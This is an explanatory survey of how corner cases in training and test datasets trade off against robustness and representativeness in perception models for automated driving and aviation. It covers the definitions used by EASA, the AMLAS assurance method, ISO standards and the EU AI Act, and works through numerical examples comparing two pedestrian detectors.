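# Trade-offs between robustness and the inclusion of corner cases in machine-learning training and test datasets

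## Corner cases, robustness and representativeness

A perception model turns the readings of a camera, a radar or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of nearby pedestrians and vehicles. To build one by machine learning, developers gather examples, label each with the correct answer, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs match the answers. They then test the model on examples not used in training. Most training and test examples show ordinary scenes, but a few, called corner cases, show something rare or difficult, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road in heavy rain.

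Developers must decide how many corner cases to include in the training and test datasets. Adding them to the training data can prevent failures in dangerous situations, but it can also make the model worse at ordinary scenes, or protect it against one kind of disturbance while making it more vulnerable to another. Adding them to the test data reveals more failures but makes the test score a less accurate guide to the failure rate on the road. Engineers, researchers and regulators use the key terms differently, so this section defines them first.

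### The data and the operating conditions

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, survey the evidence that developers can offer for the safety of a learned component. They describe the data used in machine learning as an encoding of the requirements on the model, and they distinguish two sets of data. The development team uses the *development data* to train the model and tune its settings. An independent team can hold the *verification data* and use them to check the finished model. The two sets will have much in common, but the verification data may also include cases that would be out of place in training, chosen deliberately to demonstrate a particular property.

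In machine learning, "validation" means the repeated checks that developers themselves make during training, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, lists three data sets in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning: a training set that establishes the model's behaviour, a validation set for tuning settings such as the number of layers, and a test set for assessing performance. The training and validation sets are development data. The test set counts as verification data only if the developers have no access to it.

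Both bodies of data relate to an *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The automotive industry developed the concept and aviation later adopted it, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). For a pedestrian detector, the ODD might be city streets at up to 50 km/h, day and night, in rain but not snow. EASA's definition covers the range and distribution of each operating parameter and the dependencies between parameters. For example, the permitted speed could fall as visibility falls.

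The ODD defines the inputs that the system should handle, but it does not guarantee that the system handles them well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a situation inside the ODD can still be unsafe because the specification was incomplete, the training data had gaps, or the model learned incompletely from adequate data.

### Corner cases

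A *corner case* is an input that is rare in use or deliberately constructed, and that the system should handle but is likely to get wrong. Many authors use "edge case" as a synonym, but EASA defines an edge case as rare on one parameter of the operational design domain (ODD) and a corner case as rare on at least two. For example, heavy rain alone would be an edge case, and heavy rain at four in the morning would be a corner case. The distinction matters little when deciding what to include in a dataset, so one term can cover both. Some formal definitions, such as the one in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), start from the training data rather than from the scene.

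*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) sorts driving scenarios into typical, critical and edge cases. It allows the classes to overlap because a typical scenario can carry a safety risk and a rare one may not. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* gives an example in which a model misclassifies a person printed on an advertisement on a cab. For a pedestrian detector, this kind of error would be a *false alarm*, a detection of an object that is not there, and the scene would become hazardous only if the car braked hard in response.

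Odd inputs outside the functional intent, and therefore outside the ODD, do not belong in this discussion. EASA calls them "infeasible corner cases". A snowstorm is one for the detector above, so a test that includes it measures something the detector was not designed to do.

### Representative, complete and balanced data

EASA defines a data set as *representative* when the distribution of its key characteristics resembles that of the inputs in the intended application, and as *complete* when it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain (ODD). Ashmore and colleagues add *balance*, which concerns the distribution of classes and features within the data set, regardless of their distribution in the real world. They also ask that data be *relevant*. For example, a collection of German road signs would not be relevant to a system for British roads.

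Representativeness and completeness compete. If a combination of conditions, such as a wheelchair user at night in fog, occurs once in 100,000 encounters, about 37% of random samples of 100,000 encounters will contain no example of it, even though each sample is as representative as sampling can make it. A developer who wants complete data must therefore seek out or stage examples. The result is an *enriched set*, in which rare conditions are deliberately more frequent than in use. A balanced set with as many night scenes as day scenes is also enriched, unless the vehicle does half its driving at night.

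Enriching a dataset with corner cases can introduce new faults. The University of York's *Data suitability* (2021) calls for data that neither under-samples relevant content nor contains unintended correlations. A team that adds 5,000 night images with pedestrians, and none of empty night streets, corrects the under-sampling but creates a correlation between darkness and pedestrians. The trained model may then treat darkness itself as a sign of a pedestrian, which would increase false alarms at night.

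Some practitioners use "representative" differently from EASA. The engineers and managers interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) took it to mean coverage of the situations in which the system must behave safely, which is closer to EASA's completeness. One of them complained that "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average". Two people can therefore agree that the data must be representative but have different datasets in mind, one with corner cases at their natural frequency and one with many more. Completeness and representativeness are also hard to measure. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), a research project for EASA, tested a range of methods for assessing them on aviation tasks and found that none was sufficient alone and all needed rigorous expert analysis.

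### The several senses of robustness

"Robustness" is the hardest of these terms to pin down. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, report on six workshops about neural networks for perception, held with Swedish automotive companies, including car and truck makers. Robustness came up in most of the discussions. Its technical definition is the degree to which a component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions, but the term remained elusive in the workshops, and participants typically took it to mean "something you can trust".

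To give everyone a shared understanding, the researchers resorted to a simple example, a camera-based detector of animals on the road. For each image, the detector can correctly report an animal, correctly report none, report one that is not there, or miss one that is. A miss risks a collision with the animal, while a false alarm risks emergency braking and a rear-end collision. The participants wanted a robust detector to avoid both errors despite dusk, rain, sun glare or an occasional poor image. They also agreed that this requires carefully selecting the training data, down to the height of the camera, since images taken from a car may not suit a truck. The workshops were small and informal, and Borg and colleagues describe their traceability and replicability as limited. They documented the confusion but did not measure how common it is.

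Researchers also struggle to define robustness. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) calls the concept "ill-defined", and according to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), different communities' understandings of it "overlap only a little". In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) list the meanings used in computer vision alone: plain performance on a held-out test set, generalisation within and across domains, performance on manipulated or naturally corrupted images, and resistance to adversarial attack. They propose specifying each time which aspect of performance should stay stable and against which change in the inputs. "The detector is robust" then becomes a claim someone can check, for instance that its *miss rate*, the proportion of pedestrians present that it fails to report, stays below 3% when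 there are raindrops on the lens.

Robustness in this sense measures how well performance holds up, not how good it is. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines it as the difference between a system's correctness before and after a perturbation. A uniformly poor model therefore counts as robust, as *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) acknowledges. For example, a detector that misses 40% of pedestrians in both sunshine and fog is perfectly robust to fog. A detector that misses 2% in sunshine and 6% in fog is less robust, although it performs far better in both conditions.

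For a perception system four kinds of change matter most:

- corruption, such as noise, blur or dirt on the lens;
- adversarial perturbation, a small alteration that an attacker computes in order to cause an error;
- new conditions, such as a city or a season absent from the training data;
- a shift towards a rare group, such as wheelchair users.

Ashmore and colleagues further divide disturbances into those from the environment in which the system operates, such as a fly on the lens, and failures elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens. A data set may cover one kind and lack the other.

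A formula shows how far apart these properties can be. EASA calls a model stable if small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an image, x′ is an altered version of it, f(x) is the model's output, and δ and ε are the limits on "small". According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the result of any such analysis depends strictly on how one defines "small" and "perturbation". If δ allows each pixel to change by one or two grey levels, the condition covers many adversarial perturbations but not a raindrop, which completely alters a patch of the image. A model could therefore meet the condition on every test image and still fail in rain.

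Improving one aspect of a model's performance does not necessarily improve another, and can make it worse. Ashmore and colleagues note that deep networks that are robust to random noise can still fail on adversarial changes too slight for a person to notice. Tamponi and colleagues cite batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. It has raised accuracy but made some models easier to attack with adversarial inputs. Both groups take these findings from earlier literature, and the findings do not indicate how large the effects would be in a driving system. They do show that robustness is not a single score that simply rises as more corner cases are added.

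### Two detectors and two rankings

Consider a hypothetical pedestrian detector, comparable to the one in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system whose safety argument appears in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Suppose that 99% of the hypothetical detector's encounters are ordinary and 1% are corner cases. The corner cases' *field share*, their proportion of real encounters, is then 1%. Each group is a *stratum*, a defined part of the data with its own results. The developers have trained two versions, detectors A and B, and B had more corner cases in its training data.

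| Miss rate | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encounters | 1% | 1.5% |
| Corner cases | 30% | 10% |
| Overall, in use (1% corner cases) | 1.29% | 1.59% |
| Overall, on a test set that is half corner cases | 15.5% | 5.75% |

The overall figures are weighted averages. If p is the share of corner cases, then

overall miss rate = (1 − p) × miss rate on ordinary encounters + p × miss rate on corner cases.

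For detector A, this gives 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29% in use and 15.5% on the enriched test set, where p is one half. A misses fewer pedestrians than B in use, but B looks almost three times as good as A on the test set. The ranking reverses because of p, which is the only thing that differs between the last two rows of the table.

The two detectors miss equally many pedestrians when corner cases make up about 2.4% of encounters. A misses fewer below that share, and B misses fewer above it. Moving a vehicle from a dry city to a foggy coast could raise the share past 2.4% and so change which detector misses fewer pedestrians, even if the vehicle's software stays the same.

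The detectors can also be compared by the harm their misses cause. Over 100,000 encounters, A misses 990 ordinary pedestrians and 300 in corner cases, while B misses 1,485 and 100. Choosing B therefore means 495 more misses of ordinary pedestrians and 200 fewer in corner cases. If a miss in a corner case does on average more than about two and a half times the harm of an ordinary miss, B is safer even when corner cases make up only 1% of encounters in the field. The example also leaves out false alarms. A developer can lower almost any detector's miss rate by making it report pedestrians more readily, but this causes more unnecessary braking.

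### Three conflicts

Developers in the example face three separate conflicts. When they choose the mix of training data, improving one kind of performance can worsen another. When they choose the test data, a set suited to finding failures is less suited to estimating how often those failures occur. They also can't both train on a case and keep it for testing.

Detector B gained 20 percentage points on corner cases but lost half a point on ordinary encounters. Whether such a loss occurs, and how large it is, depends on the model and the data, for instance on the capacity of the network and how closely the added images resemble the ordinary ones. A third detector that matched B on corner cases and A on ordinary encounters would miss 1.09% in use and 5.5% on the enriched set, less than either A or B in both settings. Ashmore and colleagues point out that adding inputs that are highly unlikely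 in operation, such as adversarial images with their correct labels, can reduce misclassification and make a data set more relevant to its purpose, which is a reason not to assume a loss in advance. Developers can find out whether a loss occurs only by training the model and measuring its performance on each stratum.

The conflict over test data is a matter of arithmetic, and even a perfect training method would not remove it. A *representative set* contains conditions in about the proportions met in use, so a set of 1,000 encounters would include about ten corner cases. Detector A would miss about three of them and B about one, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Average scores on common benchmarks have the same weakness, and according to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), models that score well on them may still fail in rare, safety-critical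 conditions. If half of the 1,000 encounters are corner cases, A misses about 150 of the 500 and B about 50, which leaves little doubt about where A is weak. However, A's overall miss rate of 15.5% on this set does not estimate its miss rate on the road unless someone who knows how common corner cases are there reweights the results. A *challenge set*, made up of cases chosen because they are difficult or because a model failed on them, is even less representative. If a team builds one from encounters that A has just missed, A's miss rate on it is 100% by construction.

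A case used to train a model is a poor test of it, because success on a training example is weak evidence that the model will succeed on new ones. EASA therefore counts two data sets as independent only if they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence. Frames taken a second apart on the same drive would hardly meet the second condition. Keeping the sets separate is easy for ordinary scenes, since another day's driving yields thousands more, but corner cases are scarce. If a test fleet records 100 in a year and the developers train on 80, only 20 are left for verification. Detector B would miss two of those on average and could quite possibly miss none. If the developers hold back 80 instead, they can measure the corner-case miss rate far better, though the model has only 20 to learn from. Collecting more cases eases the shortage. The order of use still matters, because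 developers can move a case from verification to training at any time, but once a model has trained on it, the case is no longer independent evidence about that model.

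## What safety guidance asks of the data, and what practitioners report

Guidance on safety-critical machine learning specifies the properties that data must have, but developers must choose and defend the amounts, such as how much of a pedestrian data set should show night, fog or wheelchair users. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the most detailed methods, developed at the University of York. The method's six stages lead from the hazards of the whole system to the deployed model. Each stage produces part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

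### From a hazard to a data requirement

The AMLAS process starts with requirements for the vehicle. In one of its examples, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. Developers then translate this into requirements they can measure on a model. For instance, the detector must detect a person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose and across the range of lighting met in operation. Pose and lighting are *dimensions of variation*, ways in which the inputs will differ in use. The list of these dimensions determines what the data must cover.

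Developers often skip this step and treat the data as the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this causes problems with rare events. If no image in the data shows a child running out from behind a bus, the project has no record that the detector should find such a child.

The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, all of which Ashmore and colleagues had already named in their survey. A relevance requirement might state that every image comes from a camera position like the one on the vehicle, which excludes aerial views. A completeness requirement might call for images taken at all times of day, in sunlight and under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and under urban street lighting. A balance requirement concerns the distribution of samples, and equal numbers in each class may not be enough. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting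 kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from male patients.

The fourth heading, *accuracy*, covers the correctness of the data, especially the labels. When a parked van half hides a pedestrian, the people labelling the image need a rule for marking the pedestrian's position, such as using the edge of the body closest to the roadway. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. Corner cases are often the hardest images to label, so some of a detector's apparent failures on them may be labelling errors.

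None of these example requirements specifies how much data is needed. A data set with one image taken at dawn satisfies "all times of day" as well as a set with 10,000 such images. To address this, AMLAS calls for a written justification that the requirements are sufficient to make a safe model possible, which may draw on expert review and statistical analysis.

### Three data sets

AMLAS adds a third data set, the *internal test data*, to the development and verification data. The development team uses it to compare candidate models on examples not used to create them. The verification data are used only after the team considers a model fit for release.

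Developers often collect more data after the internal test. For example, if a model fails more often in bright sunlight than in other conditions, the team may add sunlit images and train it again. This is one way corner cases enter the training data under AMLAS, so the final mix depends on the model's errors as well as the original plan.

Hawkins and colleagues want the people who gather verification data to test the model "to breaking point" by looking for realistic ways it could fail. Their example is a car using high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. Each condition lies within the ODD, but the combination is so unusual that a development set representing normal operation would probably not contain it. A good verification set might, because it should concentrate on challenging conditions within the ODD.

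AMLAS therefore assigns ordinary and difficult conditions largely to different data sets. This helps developers find failures, but it makes a pass mark harder to define because a detector's score depends on the mix of conditions. If the "accuracy of at least 0.93" above means the proportion of pedestrians found, detector A from the earlier example passes in use, where it finds 98.7% of pedestrians, but fails on a test set that is half corner cases, where it finds 84.5%. Detector B passes on both. A numerical requirement therefore needs either a stated mix of conditions on which it must hold or a separate threshold for each stratum.

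The 2021 guidance is also inconsistent. It tells developers to check all three data sets against the same requirements, including completeness and balance, but a verification set full of fog and ice will hardly be balanced. Developers can record a justification for the discrepancy, so the process remains workable, but the guidance doesn't settle which property should take priority.

### Why collection cannot fill every combination

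Completeness looks like something a team could achieve with enough driving. An AMLAS example about a model that recognises road signs shows why it usually can't. The model distinguishes 43 classes of sign, and its developers have divided the conditions as follows:

| Dimension | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | classes of road sign | 43 |
| Time | early morning, mid-morning, noon, late afternoon, evening, late evening, night | 7 |
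| Weather | clear, and light or heavy rain, fog and snow | 7 |
| Occlusion | 0% to 70% of the sign hidden, in steps of 10% | 8 |

The number of combinations is

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856.

If all combinations were equally common, a team photographing signs at random would need about 174,000 images, on average, to see each combination at least once. But some are extremely rare. Suppose a particular sign accounts for one in 1,000 signs, heavy snow for one in 200 encounters, night for one in ten and 70% occlusion for one in 100. If these conditions were independent, the team would meet the combination about once in 200 million signs. They are not quite independent, since snow can cover a sign, but when a combination is roughly this rare, driving further is a poor way to collect the missing images.

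One image per combination would also provide little evidence about performance. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 3% of signs in one combination, a team needs about 99 independent images with no misses. Doing this for every combination would take about 1.67 million images, almost all from conditions that are hard to find.

The count also depends on developers' choices. Dividing occlusion into steps of 5% instead of 10% raises it to 31,605. Adding road surface to the original grid, with four levels such as dry, wet, icy and snow-covered, raises it to 67,424. A data set can therefore become less complete without losing any images if developers describe the ODD in more detail. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to justify the levels into which they divide a continuous quantity, because coarse levels can make a data set's coverage look better than it is.

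Developers can fill some gaps with *augmentation*, which means altering existing images, for example by adding simulated fog, or generating new ones. AMLAS calls for this where collecting real data is infeasible or too dangerous, as with a young child crossing in front of a fast car. A simulation simplifies the world, so developers must identify how it differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety. A team can fill 5,000 combinations with artificial fog, but how much it learns about real fog depends on how realistic the simulation is.

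Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete data is impossible for most practical systems, and they ask developers to identify which combinations of conditions are missing and explain why this is acceptable. One such gap might be a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Having images of the same sign in light rain at noon, and of other half-hidden signs at dawn, could justify this gap only if the conditions do not interact. A model may recognise signs in rain and signs that are half hidden but fail when a sign is half hidden in rain, and the missing images would have revealed that kind of failure.

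### What changed in the later version of AMLAS

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York mentions no second version of its guidance on the web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, but the same group has revised one important point in a journal paper. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete. They expect the data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to be problematic.

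This largely removes the inconsistency in the 2021 text. Some remains in the paper's template for a safety argument, which still includes the claim that all three data sets are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A separate claim at the verification stage fits the new position better, because it requires the test data to be sufficient to verify the intent of a safety requirement in the operating context. The developer still has to argue how many foggy images would be sufficient.

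The paper applies the method to a stop-sign detector. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how many signs it finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places the box around each sign. It must maintain that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The levels of these six features give 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign.

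Paterson and colleagues then write five data requirements and sketch how a team might meet them:

| Property | Data requirement | Response in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera, with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team removes irrelevant signs |
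| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even where something obscures it | Trained staff label the images, and the team checks a random sample |
| Balance | Equal numbers of samples for each sign in the highway code | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Samples represent each viable combination of the six features | The team adds synthetic images because it has too few with heavy rain |

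Balancing the classes in this way has drawbacks. Merging the wildlife warnings evens out the counts, but a model trained on the merged class cannot tell one animal from another. Discarding speed-limit signs removes real examples of a common sign and moves the data away from the proportions found on the road. The example illustrates the method but includes no results from a trained model, so it does not show whether this harms the detector.

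The team's response is weaker than the completeness requirement, which covers combinations of features. The team finds and corrects a shortage of only one feature, heavy rain. A set could contain thousands of images of heavy rain and thousands of obscured signs without containing an obscured sign in heavy rain. To meet the requirement, a team would have to count the images that show each combination.

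For verification, the team in the example adds images at the extremes of each range and combinations known to be hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The team also adds fog to the images step by step until the score falls below 0.90. In the paper's illustrative plot, this happens at 0.5 on a scale of fog intensity, so the team could argue that the detector meets the requirement if normal operation never involves thicker fog. The test shows how much fog the model tolerates, but estimating the expected number of missed signs would also require knowing how often fog of each density occurs.

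Paterson and colleagues consider complete test coverage unlikely for most real systems, so they suggest adding mathematical proofs where possible. These can show that no small change to a particular image will alter the model's answer. But they do not yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications, and a proof about small changes in pixel values may have little relevance to fog or rain.

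### Aviation guidance and the attempt to measure completeness

The same conflict appears in the definitions of representative and complete data that EASA uses. A complete data set has to cover the ODD only "sufficiently", and what is sufficient depends on the project's data quality requirements. EASA's ODD includes the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range, so an applicant who specifies the ODD fully has a basis for judging representativeness. But the distribution does not show how many extra examples of a rare condition the model needs.

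EASA also divides its robustness objectives into two groups. One covers generalisation, or performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. The other covers performance under adverse conditions, including edge cases, corner cases, data from a different distribution and adversarial inputs. An applicant could address the first with a representative test set and the second with deliberately difficult cases. Keeping the two results separate would also prevent a good average from hiding poor performance in conditions such as fog.

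EASA's definition of a corner case can overlook some dangerous combinations because it requires a situation to be rare on at least two parameters, each considered separately. Rain and direct sunlight are each common in many places, but they occur together much less often, and a wet road in low sun can dazzle a camera. A search for individually rare values would miss this case, whereas an AMLAS grid with both dimensions would contain it. Developers who use EASA's terms should therefore also search for rare combinations of common values.

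Measuring whether a data set has these properties is another problem. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of the MLEAP Consortium's research project for EASA. In it, researchers from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis identify more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They group these into technical requirements that shape the ODD, development processes, and other aspects of data quality. They surveyed more than 80 references, selected applicable methods, and tried them first on small data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks such as detecting damage in photographs of aircraft.

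None of the tested methods isolated even a subset of the factors, although ideally a method would isolate each one. One reason is that most of the tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness. A developer therefore cannot tell from a poor score whether, for example, fog images are missing, the ODD omits an important condition or the data preparation was faulty, and each problem needs a different remedy.

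The MLEAP Consortium still found the methods helpful for structuring an assessment and dismissed few of them outright, though results varied with the type of data and the methods for representations of speech were unhelpful. It recommends that developers use the ODD to decide in advance what data to collect, then revise the data to correct weaknesses they find in the trained model. As in the AMLAS loop from internal test back to collection, the mix of data changes as the model fails in new ways.

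EASA describes its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. The agency is preparing formal rules. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, an article in the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026, which would add the general framework to the rules for specific areas of aviation.

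### Road-vehicle standards

Two international standards documents address similar issues for cars. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera and a correctly installed detector miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

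Testing known hazards and searching for unknown ones require different data. To test a known hazard such as low sun, a team can stage it many times and build an enriched set. Searching for unknown hazards also requires extensive driving in ordinary traffic, because a team cannot stage a situation that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore gives developers a reason to collect both kinds of data, but it does not specify how much of a training set should show rain or darkness.

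ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO normally reviews after three years, which would be towards the end of 2027. Like ISO 21448, it is not law, but a manufacturer may require its suppliers to follow it.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm (2025), proposes a way to put ISO/PAS 8800 into practice. The process covers a data set's collection, annotation, selection and maintenance. At each step developers analyse how a deficiency in the data could lead to a hazard, derive requirements for the data set and check that it meets them. The paper describes existing standards as high-level guidance and offers its framework as a way to turn the general properties in them into measurable limits.

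Automotive projects already use several kinds of measurable limits. Abbaspour and colleagues list minimum numbers of distinct objects, traffic lights or signs, the distance driven or volume of data collected in different countries, and records of weather, lighting and road type. Such limits make a requirement easy to check, but they do not establish that the chosen number is right. For example, a target of 500 hours of night driving can guide a collection team, but it needs a justification based on the model's failures at night and the harm they could cause.

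### The EU AI Act and how far it reaches vehicles

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data sets of high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, they must reflect the geographical and functional setting in which the system will be used. Providers must also look for biases likely to affect health and safety. In a presentation on the aviation rules, EASA placed this duty alongside its own objectives.

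Article 10 therefore requires both representativeness and completeness but gives no proportions for either. It allows providers to meet the requirements with a combination of data sets, so a provider could keep one set that reflects conditions in the field and another that contains many corner cases, and explain how the two work together. This fits the technical problem better than requiring every data set to have every property.

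Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against attacks such as manipulated training data and adversarial inputs. The article therefore covers more than one kind of robustness, but it does not specify how to weigh these against each other, such as whether a gain against adversarial inputs justifies a loss in ordinary scenes.

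Articles 10 and 15 do not apply directly to most perception systems in cars. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by the EU's vehicle type-approval and general safety regulations. The European Commission must, however, take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on safety-related AI under those regulations. A carmaker's binding data requirements would therefore come from vehicle law, and the two articles indicate what the Commission should consider when writing them.

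Aviation falls under a similar arrangement and shows how the Act's general requirements might be made specific. EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to the Act's section on high-risk systems, for use in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies. The Act sets out general properties, EASA turns them into objectives for aircraft systems, and the applicant still has to decide what a particular camera and task require.

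### What practitioners report

Interviews with engineers suggest that this last decision is the difficult one. *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors for Safety Critical ML Applications* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners who develop machine learning for critical uses in the automotive and telecommunications industries. They had no agreed measure of the variety in a data set and no established way to decide how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

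A team can count its night images and its snow images, but without a measure of variety it cannot tell whether 10,000 frames from one snowy drive add more than 500 frames spread across 50 drives. If the target were a share of snow images, say 5%, the first collection would count for 20 times as much as the second. Practitioners' difficulty therefore comes partly from lacking a measure of variety, and a regulation that prescribed percentages would not provide one.

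Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 participants from five companies. The participants found it hard to specify requirements in advance and often relied on driving scenarios and ODDs instead. They also reported difficulty specifying corner cases, writing specifications for data and annotations, and quantifying quality requirements. An ODD used in this way may list rain as an operating condition without specifying how much of the data should include it. EASA's version records distributions as well as ranges, so the data team could at least start from how often each condition occurs in the field.

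These accounts describe the participants' experience, while the recommendations are the researchers' own. Heyn and colleagues looked for connections between the challenges practitioners described and aimed their recommendations at the underlying causes. Habibullah and colleagues conclude that methods for ensuring data quality must be part of the development process. Both conclusions are plausible, but interviews can only show that practitioners have a problem, and neither study compared teams that followed the advice with teams that did not.

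The samples are also small, and the two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. They cannot establish how many companies lack a method for choosing the mix. Loose wording can make that choice harder. If a supplier takes "representative" to mean coverage, as the practitioners in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* did, and its customer follows EASA's definition, the supplier could deliver many more corner cases than the customer expects.

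## Deciding which corner cases to collect

A fleet of test vehicles records far more data than developers can label, so they have to choose which unusual scenes to label and which missing ones to stage or simulate. The choice depends on how they define a corner case. A team looking for scenes a person would find odd will collect different data from a team looking for dangerous errors or for inputs unlike its training data.

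### Competing definitions

Researchers in automated driving often sort corner cases into levels. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, use five, ordered by how hard each should in theory be to detect automatically:

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The values of some or all pixels | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the image |
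| Domain | The general surroundings | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where traffic keeps left |
| Object | An unfamiliar object | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Familiar objects in an unusual place or number | A storm has blown a tree onto the road |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

The examples are written "almost as stage directions", so that a team could record them. The team can also use the levels as a checklist. If all 500 cases in a collection are strange objects, the team has no examples of overexposed images.

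However, the levels reflect what people find unusual, which may differ from what a particular model has learned. One scene-level example is a rush-hour traffic jam. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann object to classifying jams as anomalies, because BMW's and Daimler's existing automated systems operate only in traffic jams.

Heidecker and colleagues, in *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, start from the consequences of an error. In their definition, an input x is a corner case if even the best available answer has a high expected loss, weighted by relevance:

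min over ŷ of Σ p(y | x) · w(x, y, c) · ℓ(ŷ, y) > τ

The sum runs over the possible correct answers y, and p(y | x) is the probability of each one given the input x. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the answer ŷ would be. The weight w is how much the error matters in the context c (for example, how close the object is). The developers choose the threshold τ.

Suppose that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and that the threshold is 1. Two hypothetical inputs then compare as follows:

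| Input | Frequency | Chance that the best answer is wrong | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant shape beside the road, either a person or a post | 1 in 50 images | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Person lying in the lane 20 metres ahead at dusk | 1 in 100,000 images | 10% | 50 | 5 |

The distant shape is more uncertain than the person in the lane, but only the person exceeds the threshold. A team that selected images by uncertainty alone would fill its data set with distant posts.

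This formula doesn't include frequency, so it could select glare that drivers meet on every clear evening, which is dangerous but not rare. To rank inputs by the total harm they cause, a team has to multiply each score by the input's frequency, and it then needs realistic weights. With the numbers above, the distant shapes would appear 160 times worse overall than people lying in the lane. Errors on those shapes are harmless, so their weight should be close to zero.

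The score also depends on good probability estimates. If a model assigns a 99.9% probability to the person in the lane being a shadow, and the team uses the model's own probabilities, the score falls to 0.05 and the team overlooks the case. Heidecker and colleagues stress *calibration*, which means adjusting a model's predicted probabilities to match how often its predictions are correct. They illustrate their definition on a toy problem with two classes and leave its use in object detection to future work.

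Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann compare an input with the training data instead. They call a new input x with correct label y a corner case if its probability under the distribution of the training data D is close to zero:

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

Corner cases can be divided into two types. In a *semantic* corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in a scene that otherwise resembles the training data, such as a bear in the street. In a *covariate* corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in snow or with a noisy sensor. The semantic type broadly covers the object and scene levels, and the covariate type covers the pixel and domain levels. Scenarios fit less well, because a single image may not contain the information needed to recognize them. For example, an image of a row of parked cars doesn't show a child hidden behind them who is about to run out.

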